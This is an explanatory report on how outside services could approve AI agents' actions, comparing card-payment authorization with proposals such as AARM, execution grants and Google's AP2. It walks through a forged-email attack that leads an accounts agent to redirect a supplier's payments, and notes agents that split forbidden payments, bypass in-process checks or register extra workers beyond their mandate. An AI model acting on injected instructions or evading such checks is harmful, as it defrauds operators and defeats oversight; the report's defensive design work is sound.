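# Real-time third-party authorization of AI agent actions, modeled on payment networks

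## What would it mean for an outside service to approve an AI agent's actions?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with limited human supervision. Companies let agents send payments, edit customer records, publish code and change the settings of live servers. Third-party authorization is a proposed safeguard that would require a party independent of both the agent and its deployer to approve a consequential action before it takes effect. It is usually modeled on card payments. When a customer pays by card, the shop asks the customer's bank to approve the sale through a network such as Visa or Mastercard, and gets an answer while the customer is still at the till.

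Parts of this arrangement already exist for payments that agents make. For other actions, such as deleting a database or emailing out a client list, there are mostly proposals, draft specifications and small tests. In this report, the *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and on whose behalf it acts. The *approval service* is the outside party that allows or refuses an action, and the *enforcement point* is the component that holds the action back until a valid approval arrives.

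### Tool calls and permission

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program gives it a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model writes a structured request to use a tool, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, defines a tool call broadly as any request made through a model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute, send or retrieve something, which includes both checking a calendar and wiring money. The review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions instead of only looking things up.

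An agent in a company's accounts office might be told to pay this month's invoices. It reads the inbox, matches invoices to orders, and writes a call to the bank's payment tool with a payee, an account number and a sum. The call is only a proposal until it gains the authority to take effect. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes the same path in general terms, from request to goal to plan to concrete operation. The safety question it raises at the end of that path is when an action generated by a model gains the authority to change something outside.

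Authentication establishes who is making a request, but a service must also authorize the request by deciding whether this particular action may happen now, on this person's behalf. The accounts agent can pass the identity check and still do damage. If a forged email announces new bank details for a supplier, the agent could log in with genuine credentials, from the right machine, and request a payment to a thief.

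Ordinary access tokens don't help much here because they grant broad permissions. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a token that lets an agent send email contains no information about the task, the recipient or what the message may contain. Asking a human every time doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an agent may reach a sensitive step hours or days after it received its instructions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) treats on-the-spot approval by the user as impractical in such cases. An approval service is appealing partly because it could answer at any hour.

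### One card purchase, from till to bank

A customer pays by card for a $100 coat. The shop sends the details to its acquirer, the bank that handles its card payments. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) require acquirers to obtain approvals for each of their merchants, so the shop doesn't have to find the customer's bank itself. The acquirer passes the request to the network, which routes it to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. In the typical purchase described in Visa's *Fiscal 2025 Annual Report* (2025), the issuer then checks the account balance or credit line. The approval travels back along the same route, and the customer leaves with the coat.

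No money moves between the banks at approval. The acquirer claims payment later, in a separate step called clearing, and Mastercard requires a separate message for it in the European Economic Area, the UK and Gibraltar. The money moves last, in settlement, when the issuer pays the acquirer the price less an interchange fee, and the acquirer pays the shop the price less its own charge. With invented fees of $1.50 and $2 on a $100 purchase, the issuer would pay $98.50, the shop would receive $98, and the acquirer would keep 50 cents before any network fees.

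Visa calls this the "four-party" model, counting the customer, merchant, acquirer and issuer but not the network. The company processed 258 billion transactions this way in its 2025 financial year, an average of about 8,000 per second.

### Why the shop relies on the answer

An approval is a short message that comes with a promise of payment, so a shop can hand over a coat even if it has never heard of the customer's bank. Visa's Core Rules (2024) require the issuer to pay the acquirer the amount due on a transaction with a valid card. In a disclosure to the Bank of Canada, Visa (2025) adds that a bank cannot unilaterally revoke a payment after authorizing it, even in an insolvency, and that Visa covers defaults in Canada so that acquirers still get paid.

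The promise holds because the banks have agreed to it. Every bank that joins Visa in Canada signs a contract that binds it to the network's rules, and a bank that breaks them risks fines, an investigation or a ban. Visa's Core Rules also limit refusals. An issuer must evaluate each transaction that properly reaches it. It must not decline whole categories of transactions, such as those from a particular place or of a particular type, unless it faces an immediate fraud threat, or the law or another Visa rule makes an exception.

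The same rulebook assigns losses in advance. Even after approval, if the customer disputes the sale, a chargeback can reverse the payment and move the loss back to the merchant's side. The acquirer has to honour that reversal, just as the issuer had to honour the original payment. Visa also takes collateral from some member banks in case they cannot settle what they owe.

All this gives the merchant its own reason to seek approval, since a shop that skips the step may lose the price of the coat. That incentive is harder to carry over to agents than the messages are. A company that runs a database gains little by holding up a deletion that arrives with valid credentials. A contract or law would have to give it a reason to wait, or the enforcement point would have to be somewhere no request could bypass. The approval service would also need something at stake, just as an issuer can lose its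 own money by approving a bad payment. Without liability for bad approvals, the service would only be offering an opinion on each action.

### The same roles around an agent

The card roles only partly fit the accounts agent. The table covers agent actions in general, and some of the gaps it shows are smaller for payments alone.

| Card purchase | Counterpart for an agent's action | Agreed yet? |
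|---|---|---|
| Customer | Operator, acting through the agent | In part: no common way to tie an agent to the legal person behind it |
| Merchant | Tool or website that the agent acts on | In part: the role is clear, but no shared rule makes it wait for approval |
| Acquirer | Some party that connects tools to the system and answers for them | **No agreed counterpart** |
| Network | Common rules and message routes | **No agreed counterpart**, only competing drafts |
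| Issuer | Approval service | **No agreed counterpart** outside payments |

The comparison is weak even in the customer's row. A payment card leads back to an account holder whom a bank has identified. An agent card is a published description of what an agent can do, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that it does not connect the agent to an identified legal person in any registry. The card can also stay online after the agent has lost its authority. The paper makes an exception for the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's scheme for purchases by agents. Under this protocol, a user signs a mandate, which records what the agent may do, and the payment service can check the signature.

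The customer may also be two parties. Surapani and colleagues separate the user from the organisation that deploys the agent, because a user may ask for something the organisation's policy forbids, and the organisation may have given the agent tools that this user has no right to use. An approval service would have to determine whose permission counts.

Several people have proposed common rules for the network, but none have been adopted. One individual draft, circulated through the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards), would let different parties build deciding and enforcing components that work together. Another, the IETF draft *Action Evidence Boundary* (2026), argues that a credential, a delegation, a permit (a signed approval for one action) and a policy decision each answer only some of the questions that matter before a system changes its records.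 The gaps are wider between organisations. Surapani and colleagues list as unresolved who may vouch for an agent's role, how quickly partners learn that a permission has been withdrawn, and whose evidence assigns responsibility after harm, which are the kinds of questions a card network settles in its rulebook.

The issuer's row lacks something more basic, an approval record that a third party can verify. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined the programming interfaces of the software that runs agents, and by its reading none of that software produces one. Without such a record, a tool at another company has to rely on the operator's word that anybody approved the action.

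### What makes the approver a third party

Many existing safeguards stop or record agent actions but are not third-party approval. One is the model's own refusal. A well-trained model may notice the forged email and decline to pay, which is useful, but the refusal comes from the component the forger was trying to fool. Surapani and colleagues hold that a model's decision to call a tool is not an authorization decision, and neither is a decision not to call it. They assume that models are unreliable judges of authority, but not that they are malicious, and would treat a model's output as one input to someone else's decision.

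Another is a filter that the operator runs between the model and its tools. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) sets out a strict version, in which no call executes unless a fixed policy returns "allow". Such a filter may well draw on better information than any outsider has, since operators know their own business. But the operator also writes the rules and can loosen them at any time. The filter is like a firm's internal limit on staff expenses, which is sensible but no substitute for the bank's separate decision. A log is weaker still, because it can only show where the money went after it has been spent.

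The independent researcher Felix B. (2026), in *External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control*, offers a test for telling these apart from real outside control. B. calls a control an external admission boundary when an action cannot begin without an allow decision from an authority outside the "executor trust domain". The executor is whatever system can carry out the action, which may be the agent, the program that runs it, or the tool's own environment. The decision must apply to the exact action that runs. A refusal, a timeout, missing evidence or an approval service that is down must all block the action, which engineers call failing closed. The executor must be unable to approve itself, forge an approval or bypass the check, and an inspector must be able to tell admitted actions from the rest.

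B. calls a control that the executor can bypass a "surrogate boundary", however strong the cryptography on its records. Suppose the accounts office hires an approval service, and the agent's program requests approval before each payment. If the agent can also read the bank password in a file, it can pay without approval, so the control fails on B.'s opening question, which is whether execution can proceed without an external allow decision. If the bank instead rejects any payment that lacks the same service's signature, the control passes on that question.

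The test has a weakness because B. never defines "trust domain", which ordinarily means the machines, accounts and people under one party's control. On a generous reading, a security team inside the operator's own company could pass every question if it had separate servers and keys. But it would not be a third party in the way a card issuer is, because the same chief executive could overrule both teams. An approval service in the full sense has to pass B.'s test and also be independent of the operator.

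B.'s rule is also stricter than card practice. Visa lets Hong Kong cardholders make a series of contactless purchases without the issuer being contacted, and requires online approval only once the purchases total more than HKD 1,000.

The document is one individual's proposal, not a standard. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and this one reached its stated expiry date on 17 November 2026. B. also seems to have a commercial interest. B.'s contact website shares its name with a product that @governance (2026) advertised in May in *AI Admissibility*. The advertisement called the product an "external admission boundary" and used nearly the same slogan as the draft. The questions are still usable because an inspector can check the answers against a real system.

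### What the comparison leaves open

A shop needs one approval per sale, but an agent may make dozens of tool calls in a single task, many of them as harmless as looking at a calendar. Somebody has to decide which calls should wait for approval and for how long. The service will also fail at times, and B. would stop every action when it does. When a card issuer does not answer in time, the card network can answer for it, which is called stand-in processing. This lets shops keep making sales, at the risk of some bad approvals.

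Errors look harder to control than in payments. A card issuer can check a balance and learn from a long history of fraud, while an approval service would have to tell a routine deletion from a disastrous one. Each false decline (refusal of a legitimate action) would delay the operator's work. Even for shopping, there is still dispute over who bears the losses. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference in November that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. Google's protocol records what each participant saw, but according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), these records don't help a customer whose agent makes an unapproved purchase.

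Card issuers can refuse transactions, but a rule bars them from declining wholesale. If every consequential action needed an approval service's consent, the service could shut an operator out of ordinary business by refusing, on its own initiative or at a government's request. No common rulebook yet limits when it may do so.

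## How would an action be submitted, decided and enforced?

An accounts-payable agent works for a company that buys packaging from a small supplier. It reads an email, apparently from the supplier, that gives new bank details and asks the company to use them for the $48,000 invoice due that day. The agent plans one tool call to change the account number in the company's supplier file, then a second to pay the invoice.

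With an approval service in place, both calls would go through the same steps. The enforcement point stops the call, locks its exact details and sends them to the service in an action request. The service checks the request and answers. If it approves, it issues a permit that works once, for a short time, and only for that action. The enforcement point uses up the permit as it lets the action through, and the service keeps a signed record. The example is fictional, and the steps come from several proposals, some by people with a product to sell.

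### Where to stop the call

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification of what such a system must do, describes four places for the enforcement point. One is a gateway on the network between the agent and its tools. The agent can't bypass the gateway if all traffic has to pass through it, but the gateway doesn't receive the user's original request unless someone sends it. A check inside the agent's own program has access to the whole conversation but is easier to bypass. A monitor in the operating system is the hardest to bypass but has the least information, since it can detect that a program has opened a network connection but not whether the connection carries an email or a payment. For agents that run entirely on an AI company's servers, such as ChatGPT, the operator depends on that company to pause each call and ask for authorization.

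*Before the Tool Call* describes an authorization check inside the agent's program, which must wait for a decision before it runs a tool. Uchi Uchibeke, the paper's author and founder of the company behind the system, concedes that an attacker who controls the program can skip the check.

The operator can do the same. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an individual's draft that the IETF has not adopted, therefore reserves its strongest rating for set-ups in which the system that carries out the action refuses to act without proof of approval. In the example, that system is the bank for the payment and the accounting system for the change of details. The bank is outside the company's control, but the accounting system may not be, and a company that runs its own could edit the supplier file directly. Outside approval is therefore easier to enforce for the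 payment than for the change that redirects it, unless a software firm hosts the accounting system and agrees to refuse unapproved changes.

### Fixing the details

The agent's payment call may say only "pay supplier 1182 for invoice 7731" and leave the accounting system to look up the account. Approval of that call would cover whatever account number the system holds when the payment runs. *From Intent to Execution Grant* rules this out by requiring every detail that affects the outcome to have one fixed value before the decision. If the recipient changes afterwards, the result counts as a different action and needs a new decision. The enforcement point therefore has to look up the account number and include it in the request before the decision is made.

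Next it computes a fingerprint of the action. In Schrock's draft, this is a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit of the action. The draft requires a standard format for actions, so that the same action always produces the same hash. The permit will refer to this hash.

The service learns a good deal about the company's business this way. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that a policy of refusing everything not expressly allowed doesn't prevent this, because the company hands over the details before the service decides. Schrock allows sensitive values such as account numbers to be sent as hashes, as long as the executing system can recompute them. The service then can't read these values, which limits what it can check.

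### What the request contains

Errico defines an action as

a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts)

where t is the tool, op the operation, p the parameters, id the identities involved, ctx the history of the session and ts the time. The agent's two requests would look roughly like this.

| Part of the request | Change of bank details | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and operation | Supplier file: update bank account | Bank: send payment |
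| Parameters | Supplier 1182, from account ending 4471 to account ending 9026 | $48,000 to account ending 9026, for invoice 7731 |
| Identities | Agent AP-3, on behalf of an accounts clerk | Same |
| Session history | Clerk's instruction: "Pay this month's invoices." Agent read an email from outside the company | Same, plus a request to change supplier 1182's account |
| Time | 09:14 | 09:15 |

An agent could write any name into a request, so the service needs a reliable way to identify it. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the agent makes a single call to the service over a connection on which both sides prove their identities, and the service relies on the identity the agent proved there.

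### Why the bank details need approval too

If only payments needed approval, a forged version of this email would work. The agent would change the supplier's account number on file without asking anyone, and the later payment request would look right. The supplier and invoice would be real, the sum would be within the agent's limit, and the account number would match the file because the agent had already changed it. Schrock singles out this kind of fraud, in which a faked or hacked business email leads to a change of payee, as one that login controls can't detect.

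The account change also redirects every later payment to that supplier, including payments that human staff make, and no spending limit applies to it because it moves no money. If the company stops the $48,000 payment but leaves the new account on file, later payments will still go to that account.

### What the service checks

*Before the Tool Call* condenses the service's job into one function:

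authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call. P is the agent's "passport", a signed document that lists what the agent may do and within what limits, so it serves as a mandate. Π is the set of policy rules for that kind of action. The function returns a decision D and a signed log entry L. It has to meet five requirements:

1. Determinism: the same inputs always produce the same decision, with no AI model involved in the evaluation.
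2. Completeness: every valid set of inputs gets a decision.
3. Fail-closed: an invalid, expired or suspended passport, or a missing policy, leads to a denial.
4. Non-bypassability: the tool call cannot run unless the decision is "allow".
5. Auditability: every decision produces a signed log entry.

The fourth is unlike the others, because it depends on the enforcement point and no code inside the service can guarantee it.

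For the payment, the service first checks that the passport is active and lists payments among the agent's abilities. It then looks up the policy for payments and checks that somebody has verified the agent thoroughly enough, on a scale that runs from a self-declaration to government ID and bank statements. Finally, it tests the payment against each rule in turn and, at the first rule the payment breaks, denies it with a reason code. The sample passport in the paper has a limit of $5,000 per transaction, which would stop the $48,000 payment. A $50,000 limit would not stop it. A list of allowed recipients would catch the new account only if it contains account numbers as well as suppliers' names.

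Rules like these are easy to test because they only compare numbers and check lists. However, the system checks each call separately, so *Before the Tool Call* acknowledges that an agent could split a forbidden payment into several small permitted ones. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting the combined effect of an agent's actions one of the main unsolved problems in the field.

Errico has the service keep a history of the session, which grows with each action:

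Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, oₙ, δₙ}

After each action, the history grows to include the action, its output, and any signals the service derives from them, such as how sensitive the data was. A rule could then require a person's approval for any payment to a payee whose account the agent has just asked to change. The history also shows that the idea of changing the account came from an outside email. Surapani and colleagues would have the service check whether the content that prompted an action has any authority to cause it, and an outside email has no authority over where the company sends its money.

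The history of a single session may not be enough, though. The agent could change a payee's account on Monday and a scheduled payment run could send the money on Thursday, with nothing suspicious in Thursday's history. The service would also need a record of when each payee's account last changed, whoever changed it.

Errico also recommends a score for how far an action has drifted from the original instruction. A language model turns the instruction and the action into lists of numbers, and the score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. I would be surprised if this

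 helped here, since changing a supplier's bank details sounds a lot like paying suppliers. It would also put a model into the evaluation, which the determinism requirement forbids.

Oswal and Cadeddu's system, which runs in private pilots, refuses any request that no rule covers and logs the type of action, so that the operator can decide whether to write a rule for it. The log keeps the names of the parameters but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to store. The system also checks a kill switch on every request, so once someone withdraws an agent's authority, the agent stops at its next action instead of continuing until its credentials expire.

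### Five possible answers

*Before the Tool Call* provides for three decisions: allow, deny and escalate to a person, although its published code does not yet implement escalation. Errico requires five. *Allow* lets the action proceed unchanged, *deny* blocks it, and *modify* lets it proceed with different parameters. *Step up* pauses the action until a person approves it, and *defer* suspends it when the service's information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory.

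The change of bank details requires a step up, so the service sends the request to the company's finance manager. Under Schrock's draft, the manager signs with a key on a personal device, and the agent can never approve its own request. A policy can require two approvers. The agent may attach a short reason, which the screen must label as unverified because anyone who fooled the agent may also have shaped the reason. The screen must also build its display from the exact text that was hashed. Otherwise a compromised system could show the manager one account number and collect a signature for another, which Schrock regards as the most serious risk in the scheme.

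A signature can't prove that the manager checked anything. In this example, the manager checks by phoning the supplier on the number already on file, and the supplier confirms that it has changed banks.

Meanwhile, the payment request has arrived. It names the new account, but the file still shows the old one, so the service defers the request. Under Errico's rules, the service holds back any action that depends on a deferred one and lets unrelated actions go ahead, so the agent can keep paying other suppliers. The rules also cap the number of deferred actions, and the service denies new ones beyond the cap.

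A *modify* decision is awkward because it changes the action the agent proposed. The service could redirect the payment to the old account, but *From Intent to Execution Grant* treats any edited action as a new one that needs its own decision. It seems cleaner to deny the payment with a reason and let the agent submit a corrected request.

### A permit for one exact action

At 09:22 the manager signs, and the service issues a permit for the change. *From Intent to Execution Grant* calls this permit an execution grant and keeps it separate from the decision, because a record of approval shouldn't be able to trigger the action by itself. A grant starts as "issued", ends as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", and can never return to "issued".

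The permit has to name the exact action because a looser one would authorize a range of actions, as a mandate does. A permit to "update supplier 1182" would let a hijacked agent enter any account number. With an exact permit, the enforcement point recomputes the hash from the requested action and refuses the action if the result differs from the hash in the permit. In the paper's worked example, a grant to send 7,500 units of a digital dollar to one recipient fails if the recipient changes.

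The permit expires quickly because the facts behind it go out of date. The supplier's confirmation and the company's bank balance were correct at 09:22 but may not be by evening. Schrock's sample approval lasts 15 minutes.

Something can change even within 15 minutes, so the enforcement point checks again when the action runs. Under the paper's rules, the policies, evidence and context must all be identical to those used to make the decision. If somebody publishes a new version of the payments policy in the meantime, the permit is no longer valid, even if the new version would allow the same payment, and the agent has to ask again.

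The final check, the use of the permit and the action must also happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise two copies of the payment request could both pass the check before the permit is marked as used, sending $96,000 in total. In each of 100 trials in the paper's test, 32 simultaneous requests tried to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. But the test program kept its grants in one computer's memory. In a real payment, the list of permits and the bank's ledger belong to different companies, and the paper leaves it to implementers to join them. The bank could keep its own list of used permits and update it in the same database transaction as the payment, but the service would then need a fast way to tell the bank about revoked permits.

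A permit can be valid even if the decision behind it is wrong. If the manager had approved forged details without phoning anyone, the permit would still have been valid, and the paper states explicitly that its checks don't establish whether the evidence is true.

### The record

The enforcement point makes the change at 09:23, and the service completes its record.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Supplier 1182: replace account ending 4471 with account ending 9026 |
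| Requested by | Agent AP-3, on behalf of an accounts clerk, 09:14 |
| Decision | Step up, because the request changes where payments go |
| Approval | Finance manager, signed 09:22 |
| Permit | Issued 09:22, valid until 09:37, used 09:23 |
| Result | Supplier file updated |
| Proof | Service's signature, and the hash of the previous record |

The service now returns to the deferred payment. The account matches the file, a person has approved the change, and the sum is within the agent's limit, so the service allows the payment and issues a second permit, which produces a second record.

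Errico requires a signed record of every action, including denied ones, with the policy that applied and the session history at the time. Each record contains the hash of the previous one, so anyone who edits or removes an old entry breaks the link to the next. Oswal and Cadeddu let customers export their records and check them with a separate tool that doesn't rely on the vendor's systems. But they acknowledge that someone with access to both the database and the signing keys could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only a person with an earlier copy could tell, so an operator that expects a dispute should take copies regularly.

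### Hold first, release later

Card networks can approve a sale that may still change or fall through. A hotel doesn't know at check-in how much a guest will spend, so it requests a preauthorization for an estimated amount, and the issuer sets that much aside. Mastercard advises acquirers to use a preauthorization whenever the amount is an estimate or the sale might not go ahead, for instance because the goods may be out of stock. The acquirer then has 30 days to claim the money. A final authorization, for a sale whose amount is fixed, allows seven days, and the claim must equal the approved amount.

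If the guest cancels or spends less, the merchant generally has 24 hours to send a reversal, which cancels or reduces the approval. A merchant that needs more time can send another request, either for zero to extend the hold or for a positive amount to extend and increase it. The issuer must release the hold by the end of the protected period. On Maestro, Mastercard's debit brand, the issuer must accept any final amount up to the preauthorized amount, but the preauthorization expires after 20 minutes, with some exceptions.

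An approval service could borrow the two stages by having the accounting system store the new bank details as pending for two days, keep the old account active, and notify the supplier at its existing address. The bank would hold the payment in the meantime. If the email were a forgery, the real supplier could object before any money moved, even if the finance manager had skipped the phone call. Deletions could work the same way, with the system hiding records for a week before erasing them. An email can be held in an outbox, but it can't be reliably recalled after it is sent.

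A card reversal is easy partly because it happens before the money moves, so it only cancels a promise to pay. Undoing a finished action is harder. If forged bank details stay on file for a month, restoring the old ones does not recover the payments sent in the meantime. When other actions depend on a change, holding it before it takes effect is more useful than being able to undo it later.

Holds aren't directly compatible with exact permits, because a card sale may settle below the preauthorized amount, while an execution grant covers a single fixed action. A service could approve a hold for up to $50,000, then issue an exact permit when the final sum is known.

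### When an action brings new powers

Some purchases give an agent new capabilities that a refund doesn't remove. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent authorized to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The price, payment and delivery are all in order, but the computer comes with an administrator credential that can reach outside networks. That credential may keep working even if the agent gets a refund.

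A service that checks only transactions cannot catch this. Two purchases can have identical records but give an agent different powers, and the service has to give both the same answer, so it will be wrong about one of them. Spending limits don't help much either, because an agent can exceed its mandate without spending anything. In another of Zhu and Wang's cases, an agent signs up for four free workers under four names when its mandate allows one.

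The proposed remedy has six steps: propose, reserve, dispatch, quarantine, resolve and activate. The service approves the purchase, sets aside the money and lets the order go out. Whatever the provider returns goes into a vault that the agent can't open. The service then uses the provider's records to work out what the new resource can do, and makes a second decision about whether the agent may use it. If approved, the agent gets a reference that works only through a broker, not the credential itself, and each protected use needs a single-use permit. The rules can also cover combinations of powers. For example, an agent may have the power to read sensitive data or the power to publish, but not both at once.

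Cloud companies already check some of what an action would allow afterward. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, requires one permission to start a server and another to give that server a particular role, which determines what the server can access. A card issuer doesn't have to make this kind of check, because it approves a payment and doesn't need to consider how the customer will use the purchase.

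Zhu and Wang's software rejected all 40 of the unsafe sequences they had prepared, but the method assumes that the service can trust the provider's records and that nothing reaches the agent by another route. If the accounts agent opened an account with an invoice-checking website, the site would probably show it a password or access key immediately. Zhu and Wang would not let an agent activate a resource that did this unless a gateway stood between the agent and the resource, which would rule out many online services as they work today.

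## What have card networks and standards bodies already built for agents?

Companies have put parts of this design into service only for payments. Visa and Mastercard have products that let an agent pay by card. Along with Google, they have published formats for identifying an agent and recording what its user allowed. They designed most of this for shopping, where merchants' websites try to keep bots out.

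### Telling an approved agent from a bot

Online shops use software that blocks automated visitors, including shopping agents. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol with the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare on 14 October 2025 so that shops could recognise approved agents and let them in (Visa, 2025).

Visa approves the agents and keeps the registry. An approved agent uses a private key to sign its requests to a shop's website. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that the shop, or the company that delivers its web pages, checks the signature against Visa's registry. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says that the shop does this by using the request it received to rebuild the text that the agent should have signed. If somebody altered the request on the way, the check fails.

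The message includes the agent's intent to view or buy a particular product, and whether the customer has an account or has dealt with the shop before. It can also carry payment details. None of this shows what the customer agreed to. If a malicious web page hijacked a registered agent, the agent's signature would still be valid. The protocol also runs between the agent and the shop, so it doesn't by itself give the issuer any more information.

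Mastercard has its own registration process for agents that use its Agent Pay product, according to the website Legal Context Protocol. A company that builds an agent may therefore need separate approval from each network. On 10 September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa (2026) announced that they had begun work on a common "know-your-agent" framework, named after "know your customer", the identity checks that banks make on their clients. Ant International runs Alipay+, which links digital wallets to merchants.

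The framework aims for each agent to be traceable to a verified operator, cardholder or business, meet shared security and behaviour requirements, and remain under continuous monitoring. Traceability would provide the link to a legal person that agent cards lack.

The agent identity framework from Ant International, Visa and Mastercard is so far only a plan. Each network will still verify agents and make its own decisions, so Visa could refuse an agent that Mastercard had accepted. The companies will work through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank, and the announcement covers payments in Singapore. Vaughn objects in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard* that the framework has no specifications, governance or timeline.

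### Recording what the user allowed

On 17 September 2026, Mastercard introduced an Agent Pay option that lets people give an agent a virtual card. The cardholder can cap the agent's spending, restrict it to certain retailers or require approval before each checkout (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). Sataua doesn't say whether Mastercard or the issuer applies these limits when a payment comes in. According to Legal Context Protocol, the merchant needs little new technology because Agent Pay's payment tokens fit into the standard card fields on a checkout page.

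A spending cap doesn't record what the user asked for, so Mastercard developed a second format with Google, called Verifiable Intent, to do that. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, announced it on 5 March 2026 in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, and planned to build it into Agent Pay within months.

The specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), is a draft numbered 0.1. It sets out a chain of three signed records:

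1. A credential provider, such as a bank or digital wallet, links the user's card to a key on the user's device. This record lasts about a year.
2. The user signs the limits with that key and names the agent's key as the one allowed to act within them. This record lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
3. The agent signs the details of the actual purchase. This record lasts about five minutes.

The agent splits the third record in two. The card network receives the payment details and the merchant receives the basket contents, with a matching code in both parts to show that they belong to the same purchase. If the user is present and confirms the exact order, the agent doesn't sign anything, and the user's signature is valid for about 15 minutes. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless login, the user must also pass a biometric check, such as a fingerprint,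 before the agent can complete a purchase.

Software can enforce only some of what the user writes down. Mastercard's format requires software to check the amount, payee and merchant at the time of purchase, but treats a product's name, brand, colour and size as background information. One of Mastercard's examples is an instruction to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. An agent that spent $290 there on a racket of the wrong size could pass the automatic checks.

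### A purchase under Google's protocol, message by message

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, has a similar design. The sample data in AP2's *Agent Authorization* describe a shopper who wants an agent to buy one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, women's size 9, from a shop called Demo Merchant, without the shopper present.

AP2 uses two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while the payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that release it. Each starts as an "open" mandate, which contains only limits, and the agent later adds a "closed" one for one exact purchase. The shopper approves the limits on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on fixed code without a language model. The sequence below follows AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

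| Step | Message | From and to | What the recipient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft open mandates, with the shopper's limits, the agent's public key and an expiry time (one hour in the sample) | Agent to trusted surface | Shows the terms to the shopper |
| 2 | Signed open mandates | Trusted surface to agent | Stores them while it shops |
| 3 | Signed checkout with the order's details | Merchant to agent | Writes closed mandates that contain a hash of this checkout, and signs them |
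| 4 | Open and closed payment mandates | Agent to credential provider, and sometimes the card network | Checks the signatures and limits, then releases a payment credential |
| 5 | Payment credential, with open and closed checkout mandates | Agent to merchant | Checks the order against its own copy and the shopper's limits |
| 6 | Payment credential | Merchant to its payment processor | Checks that the credential belongs to this checkout, then processes the payment |
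| 7 | Signed receipts for the checkout and the payment | Merchant and processor to agent, with the payment receipt also going to the credential provider | Keeps them as evidence |

For a card purchase, step 6 is followed by the usual request to the issuer. AP2 doesn't give the issuer a separate role, though an issuer could act as the credential provider and check the payment mandate itself.

The hash works much as it does in Schrock's draft. If the merchant changed the price after step 3, the order would no longer match the mandates. The payment credential also resembles a permit, because the provider releases it only after a check and must restrict its use.

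If the shopper's mandate contains a limit that a company's software doesn't recognise, AP2 requires the check to fail. The merchant can then ask the shopper to approve the purchase directly. All checks must run in fixed code, even at a company that uses a language model for other work. The protocol treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. It also requires the agent to reveal only the limits that matter for the purchase, so Demo Merchant wouldn't learn which other shops the shopper had approved.

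The process is simpler when the shopper is present. In another of AP2's samples, a shopper buys a $150 rabbit and signs the exact order instead of a set of limits. An ordinary online checkout could often replace the protocol in such cases, according to AP2 itself.

How independent these checks are depends on who fills AP2's roles. The signature in step 2 can rest on a credential from an outside issuer that the merchant trusts. The company that provides the agent can instead sign on the shopper's behalf after getting consent in its own app, but then everyone else has to trust that the company asked. AP2 also allows one company to fill all five roles, which would leave no third party. The merchant checks the limits on the goods but gains a sale by accepting the order. An independent credential provider in step 4 is therefore the closest thing in AP2 to an outside approval service.

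That provider checks whether the purchase matches the mandate, which the agent drafted in step 1. If a hijacked agent drafted a mandate that was too permissive, the shopper would have to notice it on the approval screen.

### Limits that span several purchases

A mandate to buy one pair of sneakers should work only once. Under AP2's rules, the agent must not present an open mandate again unless the earlier attempt was rejected, and after a successful purchase it reduces what the mandate still allows. The agent is therefore responsible for tracking how the mandate is used, even though the protocol treats it as a potential attacker. AP2's verification steps for merchants and credential providers don't include checking for earlier uses. A credential provider could keep its own count, but it would miss purchases made through other providers.

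Longer mandates make this more serious. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent allowed to spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases fit within the limit, but the fourth takes the total over it. The card is still valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong.

EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, proposed "Intent Services" to solve this in a draft framework published on 1 September 2026. The services would be a shared record of what the consumer has allowed. Authorized companies could consult and update it before, during and after a payment, and it could let an issuer see what the consumer had allowed. EMVCo presents the services as a complement to signed records such as Verifiable Intent. The comment period closed on 30 September, and no company has to adopt the framework.

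The need for a running total is even clearer when agents buy from other software. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) reported the launch of a Mastercard service for such payments in June. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration of Mastercard's tools in which a granola bar maker gives an agent $400 to run a social media campaign. The agent buys advertising space, images, music and a script.

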